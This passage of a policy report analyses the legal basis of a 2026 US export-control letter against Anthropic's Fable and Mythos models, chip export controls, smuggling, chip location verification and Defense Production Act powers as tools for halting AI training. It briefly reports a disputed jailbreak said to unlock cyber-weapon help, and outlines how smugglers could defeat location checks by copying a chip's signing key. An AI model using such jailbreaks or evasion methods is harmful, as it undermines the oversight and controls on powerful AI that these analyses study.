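David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly used export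 controls as a last resort when it refused.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which is routine defensive work. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when the company ran the same tests on them. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

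These tests are good evidence that the Amazon report revealed no new hacking ability, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might have got Fable to do. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and the model underlying Fable was unusually capable. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and an earlier Mythos model succeeded more often, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

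A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain why Mythos needed controls, since Anthropic had deliberately released Mythos with fewer safeguards. Semafor also reports a concern that some organisations with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits an export order better than the jailbreak does, although a licence requirement limited to those organisations would have addressed it.

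The government has not published its evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

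The case for a worldwide ban looks weak on the public record, though officials may have had classified information. They did not have to prove their case to anyone before the models went offline, and a government that wanted to stop something dangerous quickly might value that.

### How the letter worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent statute behind US controls on civilian goods, software and technology that also have military or intelligence uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations control transactions, so BIS can require a licence only when someone exports a covered item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.

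Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a San Francisco company that gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa has legally exported it to Canada, even if the code never leaves the United States. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

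BIS normally creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every company. It can also impose one on a single company by sending an is-informed letter, which is private and takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and they often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

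The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the July hearing that BIS did not need their formal sign-off for an is-informed letter and that this one had not gone through interagency review. The Commerce Department could therefore act alone, three days after the models' release.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code (part of the 2018 Act), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the section, as they read it, requires before officials can label something an emerging technology. If it had not, a court would have an obvious ground for striking down that half of the letter's legal basis.

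The other provision, section 744.22(b) of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for the letter itself. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific transactions when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

That provision is an awkward basis for an order covering every foreigner in the world, because many of them, such as a nurse in Norway, are not a plausible route to Russian military intelligence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

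The controlled item was also new. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of some models on the control list, while Lutnick's letter names the models themselves. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter does not identify that item.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Fable's customers sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back, but they never received a copy of the model's weights. If that exchange was not an export, the Commerce Department had no power to require a licence for it.

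Industry had good reason to think it was not. In three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises, BIS took a narrow view of what cloud companies export:

- In 2009 it decided that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to produce controlled data and sends the data abroad.
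- In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it found that letting people use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

The 2014 opinion is closest to Fable's case. All three opinions depended on particular facts, and BIS did not intend them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. But companies built a large industry on them, and they were still on the BIS website in June.

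The meaning of "release" creates a similar difficulty for the part of the order covering foreigners inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology. Theoretical or potential access does not reveal it, and a brief look at an item may not either. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Someone chatting with Fable learns less about how it was built than someone with a program's object code learns about how that program was built.

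The government has two plausible replies. One concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Enough access to a model might therefore amount to acquiring much of the technology. But an ordinary user asks far too few questions for that, and BIS has not treated access to object code as a release under the deemed-export rule, even though object code can be reverse engineered.

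The other reply is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, which Rozenshtein thinks is arguable. The regulations cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer containing the information needed to build them might be an export when a foreigner receives it. This would support a rule against particular answers. To justify cutting off all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, which depends on the disputed jailbreak.

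Congress was already trying to settle the question of remote use before the letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the commerce secretary found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate. The new bill was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

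The sponsors' explanations do not help the Commerce Department. In the House debate on the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), Republican Mike Lawler said that existing controls on physical exports "do not apply to remote access". Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority. A court might give this little weight, because one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and the sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips.

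BIS has since moved further into this area with a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The rule covers rented computing power, not the prompting of a finished model, but it makes BIS's old opinions look like a less reliable guide to what the bureau will do next. BIS can change its interpretation of the statute without Congress, though it cannot widen the statute itself.

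The strength of the legal basis depends heavily on what the government is trying to control. Sending a copy of the weights abroad or giving one to a foreign employee fits the idea of an export well, but ordinary use of a hosted model does not.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A court nearly had to rule on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its employees in Canada gave it a direct interest in the rules on foreign users. Legion argued, among other claims, that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction to block enforcement.

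The administration lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether remote use is an export or whether the military-intelligence provision can support a worldwide ban, so the case set no precedent for or against future letters of this kind.

The suit also suggests how long such an order might last. A customer found lawyers and sued within 11 days, over two models that had been on the market for three days. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It had other models to sell, had filed confidentially to go public, and could expect a quick settlement.

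### A lab that sells nothing

A halt would have to stop training, so the harder test is a lab that trains a new model in the United States and keeps it in-house, with no customers and no planned release. The table shows whom BIS would reach by sending this lab a letter worded like the one to Anthropic, and whom it would reach with a narrower letter covering only the weights.

| Person or place | Letter covering only the weights | Letter worded like the one of 12 June |
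|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents on the staff | No effect | No effect |
| Foreign staff in the US who handle the weights | Need a licence to continue | Need a licence to continue |
| Foreign staff in the US who only prompt the model | No effect | Need a licence, on a disputed reading of "release" |
| The lab's offices and data centres abroad | Cannot receive the weights without a licence | Cannot receive the weights or use the model remotely without a licence; the ban on remote use is open to challenge |

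Citizens and permanent residents could still finish the training run, start a larger one, test the result and use it to help design a successor. None of this is an export, and Lutnick's letter does not restrict training or compute. If the lab employed only citizens and permanent residents, it could comply without changing anything.

Most labs employ some foreign researchers, so compliance would be inconvenient for them, but much easier than it was for Anthropic in June, because checking the nationality of a few thousand staff is far easier than checking that of hundreds of millions of users. The lab would have to restrict access to the weights, perhaps move some people to other projects, and apply for licences. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could need licences too. If the lab rented its chips, it might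 also need licences for the cloud company's foreign technicians, because the 2011 opinion excuses the cloud company from obtaining them but does not settle what the customer must do.

A hypothetical lab might have 1,000 technical staff, including 300 foreign persons, 100 of whom handle weights. A letter limited to weights would disrupt the work of those 100, while a broad one would keep all 300 away from the model. The broad letter would slow the lab and might stop some projects, but the other 700 could still supervise a run on 20,000 chips. The size of the slowdown is uncertain and would depend on where staff were born and what visas they held, rather than on how dangerous the model is.

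The order could even make the model less safe. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the longer run, it would also make foreign experts harder to recruit. The administration seems to have recognised part of this in June, since it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction after two weeks.

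BIS would also have to know the model existed. Its June letter named two products that Anthropic had publicly announced, and BIS sent it after a warning from another company that had tested one of them. An unreleased model has no public name and no customers who might complain. BIS could instead define the controlled item by a technical threshold. Mayer Brown suggests it might publish one through a temporary category in the control list, which would apply to all developers. That would be fairer and more predictable than private letters, but the rule would still cover only exports. The Remote Access Security Act would be similarly limited, since it concerns use by foreign persons.

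A letter would be more useful for preventing companies from evading a domestic halt by going abroad. If Congress or the president stopped large training runs in the United States by other means, companies would be tempted to move partly trained models to foreign data centres and finish training them there. BIS could forbid those transfers, and its legal authority would be strongest in this case because the weights would actually leave the country. It would have to act before a developer published the weights, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available and a licence requirement could not recall the copies.

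The government could also use the threat of a letter as leverage. Unlike the lab in the example, a real frontier developer has models on sale and depends on the revenue. Officials could ask it to pause a training run and imply that its products might otherwise become subject to export controls. Kessler came close to describing this approach for releases at the July hearing, pointing out, S&P Global reported, that BIS could restrict the models of developers who ignored the voluntary framework and that the industry now understood this. Anthropic promised early access and joint research, which went well beyond keeping its models away from foreigners, so the pressure can win concessions that the law behind it does not require.

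Anthropic was giving up relatively little, however, and got its products back in under three weeks. A company told to abandon its next model might decide it would lose less by suing, especially since the claim over remote use is the weakest part of the government's case. And the government could not threaten the sales of a lab that had enough private funding to operate without selling anything.

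## Controlling where advanced chips go

BIS had restricted AI hardware for nearly four years before it tried to restrict a model. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. These controls have a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter, because a chip that leaves the country is plainly an export. In a halt, they would mainly slow developers abroad, since they hardly affect the chips American companies use at home.

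### How the controls work

An exporter first checks whether its product is on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. The main entries for AI are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers containing them.

Under rules from October 2023, BIS sorts chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A score of 4,800 puts a chip in the strictest category. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training frontier models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 can also fall into the strictest category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. Without this second test, a buyer could get round the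 limit by linking many small chips.

If the product needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. Committees settle disagreements among the departments that review applications, and the government has 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president. A licence can carry conditions, but officials in the other departments told Congress's auditor, GAO (2025), that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard terms.

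Export controls restrict buyers as well as products. The Entity List names foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence, and exporters must find out who their customers really are. Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips, paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures in 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know its customer was an alias for a Chinese military university on the list.

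Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and many never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rules extend American controls to certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under one of these rules. Bosch's subsidiaries had made sensors and car software in plants that depended on American technology and supplied them to the Chinese company Huawei without a US licence.

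Huawei has also allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A January 2025 rule addresses this kind of deception by requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless its designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise.

Violators risk up to 20 years in prison and civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value. The equipment maker Applied Materials paid that maximum, about $252 million, in February 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

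### Money, staff and delays

BIS is gaining money and enforcement posts while losing the people who write rules and review licences. The table's 2027 column shows the administration's request, which Congress may not grant in full.

| | Earlier figure | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million (2025) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 | 669 |
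| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The budget figures come from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) and from Miller & Chevalier, which reports a $44 million increase for 2026. The earlier staffing figures come from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025) and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler gave Congress the remaining figures and said the bureau's agents had more cases and leads than they could handle.

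The table counts positions, some of which are vacant. By April 2026 BIS employed 101 fewer people than in 2024, a fall of 19%, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That implies a workforce of about 430. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the unit that writes rules and reviews licences had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. The office for working with allies on export controls had no staff. BIS hoped to add 100 staff by July, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

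Licences now take longer to process. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July that the average wait had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS also processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than its average for 2019 to 2023. Bloomberg's sources blamed Kessler's insistence on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

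By July 2026, BIS had also added no companies to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, S&P Global reported. It had added 465 entries in 2023. Warren cited reports that the administration had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. When BIS is slow to list known front companies, much of the work of identifying them falls to exporters.

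A halt would need agents to pursue smugglers, and engineers and licensing officers to define the limits, write conditions into thousands of licences and update them as chips improved. Other departments could help BIS with some of this work. In its announcement of the November 2026 rule on China's remote access to chips, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

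### Chip policy since January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have given the US government a say over AI computing in most of the world. According to Jenner & Block, it divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by agreeing to security standards, reporting requirements or a deal with the government. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none.

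The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not send these weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. Models with published weights were exempt. None of this limited training inside the United States, but a later government planning a halt would have inherited security rules for the most valuable models and a worldwide system of chip quotas. The Trump administration, which never enforced the rule, formally repealed it on 19 November 2026.

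Policy on chip sales to China tightened and then loosened in 2025. In April BIS restricted chips that American companies had designed to fall below the existing limits. It reversed course that summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump called the payment a tariff, though the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

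The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, which is more than three times the threshold. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, and began judging each application individually, subject to conditions on security, testing and supply. The revenue share gives the government a financial reason to keep approving sales.

In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half-owned by firms on the Entity List and certain other blacklists. Days later China announced new limits on exports of rare-earth magnets, partly justifying them by citing the American rule. Under the trade truce that followed, BIS postponed the rule to November 2026. A president who wanted to tighten controls during a halt would face similar retaliation.

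Policy tightened again on 31 May 2026, when BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. Trump administration officials dispute that the gap existed.

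The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further by regulating how buyers use chips after export. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that rents significant computing power to Chinese firms. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The table gives the main positions in early December 2026.

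| Buyer | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Company in China buying the H200 or similar | Licence; BIS judges each case |
| Company in China buying stronger chips | Licence; BIS presumes refusal |
| Foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence, wherever it is |
| Overseas data centre supplying significant computing power to Chinese firms | Licence, with an exemption for recommender systems |
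| Company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, unless the company or its parent has its headquarters in the US and the exporter reports the sale |
| American company using the chips in the United States | No licence |

### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little BIS knows about where chips go after they leave the country.

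The largest known prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an earlier case in which traders sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or about $37,500 each, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, over three times the number in the earlier example of a 20,000-chip training run. The real number is probably lower, because the accused were allegedly moving whole servers, which contain other costly parts.

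C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that smuggling routes were still active in September. Chinese universities had acquired restricted chips, and other shipments had passed through Southeast Asia. The group also examined who owned an importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny, though the size of those purchases does not prove smuggling.

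Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned in November 2026 amid questions about chip diversion and a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and argued in written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

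Chinese companies can also get American computing power without moving any hardware. At the same hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Some customers buy access to American models instead of chips. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers in Beijing who pass customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad.

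### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could help BIS find smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with a digital signature that proves its identity. The server times the reply to work out how far away the chip could be. Satellite positioning would work badly because its signals rarely get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

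No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. The chip can be no farther away than half the distance a signal covers in the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres away by cable. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

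A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. An honest operator can reduce the uncertainty by using a server close to the data centre. The method also works poorly near borders. For example, a 300-kilometre circle around Hanoi includes part of China.

The most direct way for a smuggler to defeat the check is to extract the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies and copy it to a computer near the landmark. That computer would pass the check while the real chip worked elsewhere, so the key needs strong protection inside the hardware. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Regulators would know that it had stopped replying, but not whether it was smuggled, in storage or broken. The check also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese developer renting one in Malaysia.

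*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the method feasible at a significant cost. It argues that the method would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. The paper favours a central system run by an independent, BIS-certified organisation, which would keep track of where each chip should be even after several changes of owner. Physical inspections would follow up suspicious results. Those inspections would need people, and BIS would have only a few dozen staff abroad even if every position were filled.

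The industry's position on chip tracking has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Democratic congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia can impose this requirement through its contracts, but it can also relax it.

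### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory for exported chips. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying a covered chip's location before the chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. Licence holders would have to report diversion. An earlier text, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts several verification methods, including landmark servers, on-site audits and periodic certificates from American companies that run the chips themselves.

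The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*), a week after the Super Micro indictment. Senators have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His support improved their chances because his committee oversees export controls, but none of the three was yet law.

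A narrower measure, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report smuggling. The Senate passed it without opposition on 20 May, and it was then pending in the House, according to wtfvote.us's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

The Chip Security Act's most important omission for a halt is that it does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes this clause and argues that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause says only that they are not required. Chipmakers could still add them, and a later Congress could demand them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that future hardware might let regulators lock or slow a chip remotely. Without that hardware, a government that found a forbidden training run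 abroad could not switch it off remotely.

### Using chip controls in a halt

A government enforcing a halt could refuse licences for all large chip exports, or allow them on condition that nobody used the chips for training above the limit. BIS took a step towards such conditions with its November rule, which makes a licence depend on whose work a data centre does and separates recommender systems from more sensitive uses. A halt would require a distinction that is harder to draw, between running finished models and training new ones, because both are often done on the same chips.

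New conditions would mostly apply to new sales. BIS could forbid the owner of older chips from moving them to another country or selling them to a prohibited buyer. If the owner kept them in place and began a forbidden training run, BIS might have no export or transfer to control. BIS could punish the owner by refusing to license its next order, which would work best on companies that still expected to need American chips.

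Exporters have to keep records for five years, and BIS can demand them. Officials could use these records, along with the reports the November rule requires for American-owned facilities in the five high-risk countries, to help estimate who holds large numbers of chips abroad. CNAS proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. These notices would be a useful start for an inventory but would leave out chips sold inside the United States.

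The most serious weakness of export controls is that they generally don't cover chips sold and used inside the United States. Nvidia can sell 100,000 chips to an American company in Texas without approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the company can use them for a training run of any size. Export controls give BIS no clear power to cancel the sale, inspect the data center or stop the run.

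BIS has one indirect way to influence the domestic supply of chips. It investigates imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict those that threaten national security. Trump has already used Section 232 to put tariffs on semiconductors. Since American data centres depend on chips made in Taiwan, a president could in principle also use it to limit imports of them. No president has done this to slow AI, and it would not shut down existing data centres.

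### The division of computing power

No complete count of the world's AI chips exists. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of global capacity, and companies have built a great deal since. It also sorted computers by location, so it would have counted a Malaysian data centre that served Chinese customers as Malaysian. The five-to-one ratio is therefore rough, and the gap today could be somewhat wider or narrower.

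A gap of that size gives the United States some time. Suppose American developers stopped training while China had a fifth of American capacity. If Chinese capacity then doubled every year, it would take about 2.3 years to match what the United States had when it stopped. If export controls held Chinese growth to 50% a year, it would take about four. These growth rates are illustrative, but they suggest that controls might add a year or two in which to negotiate an agreement with China.

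However, a rival does not need to match total American capacity to train one powerful model. If CNAS's middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is right, those chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 87 days if they were gathered in one place and ran at the speed assumed in the earlier example. That is four times the old federal reporting threshold. In practice, smugglers scatter their chips among many buyers, which makes such a run much harder. Controls are therefore better at limiting how many large projects China can run at once than at preventing a single well-funded one.

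China can also make its own chips. Over a long halt, controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than controls on finished chips, because they limit how quickly Chinese factories can replace the chips China cannot buy. Equipment controls depend on allies that make some of the essential machines, and BIS has lost the staff who worked with those allies.

The same division limits what export controls can do at home. If roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, most of the chips that a halt would have to restrain are already there, and their owners need no export licence to use them there.

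## Commanding companies through the Defense Production Act

Unlike export controls, the Defense Production Act applies directly to what American companies do at home. It lets a president decide whose orders a business fills first and, in some cases, what the business may do with its own materials and buildings. No other power that survived 2025 comes as close to covering a training run inside the United States. But presidents have nearly always used the Act to increase production, and it is unclear whether they could use it to stop AI companies from making a product.

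### The three remaining titles

The Act dates from September 1950, and three of its original seven titles are still in force.

Title I of the Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business, make companies accept those orders, and decide how they distribute and use certain resources.

Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things it needs for national defense. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for work under the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. In 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to invest $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. By October 2026 the administration was putting money into a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according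 to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Title III would do little for a halt, though the government could try to use it to subsidize equipment for enforcing one, such as chips with built-in location checks.

Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry clause and several powers. One lets the government demand information from companies, and Biden relied on it for his AI reporting rules. Another lets competing companies cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

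The Act's definition of "national defense" extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for turning the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. A government worried that an AI model could attack banks or power grids could easily describe a halt as national defense, but showing that Title I authorizes one would be harder.

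### Priority orders

When a federal agency places a priority order, known as a rated order, the supplier must normally accept it and fill it before its ordinary orders. The supplier also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so that a parts shortage further down the supply chain does not delay the work. The two ratings are DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders.

BIS, which licenses chip exports, runs the system that handles most of these orders, so it would also handle Title I orders for chips and data centres.

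The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders, including for software. Such an order would require an AI developer to serve the government first, with the same product other customers get. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis for the website Lawfare, describes this part of Title I as well-established law.

A government could try to slow training by buying so much computing time that developers had little left. If a developer owned 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example and the government claimed 80,000 of them, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 145 days instead of 29. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, the government would pay this one developer about $1.4 billion a year. Officials would also have to find defence work for the 80,000 chips, and the run would still finish.

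### The allocation power

The allocation power is broader and less familiar. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

The terms "materials", "services" and "facilities" cover most of what a training run needs. The Act defines materials to include components and products, which would cover chips. It defines facilities to include nearly all buildings other than farms, churches and private homes, which would cover data centres. Rented computing time appears to be a service.

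The Commerce Department's regulations provide for three types of allocation order. The last column of the table shows how a government might use each type against large training runs, though no administration has tried this.

| Type of order | What it requires | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | A company reserves capacity for defence orders that the government expects to place | Reserve part of a large data centre |
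| Directive | A company does something or refrains from doing it, which can include not using certain materials or facilities | Forbid training runs above a limit |
| Allotment | A company uses no more than a set amount of a resource for a given purpose | Cap the chips or computing time that go to training |

The president has delegated these powers among several departments. Commerce handles most industrial goods and facilities, while the Energy Department handles electricity. Before either department can act, another official must determine in writing that the programme it would support is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The defense secretary does this for military programmes, and the homeland security secretary for most civilian ones. A halt justified by the danger to hospitals and power grids would probably start with a determination from Homeland Security and reach companies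 as a directive from Commerce's BIS.

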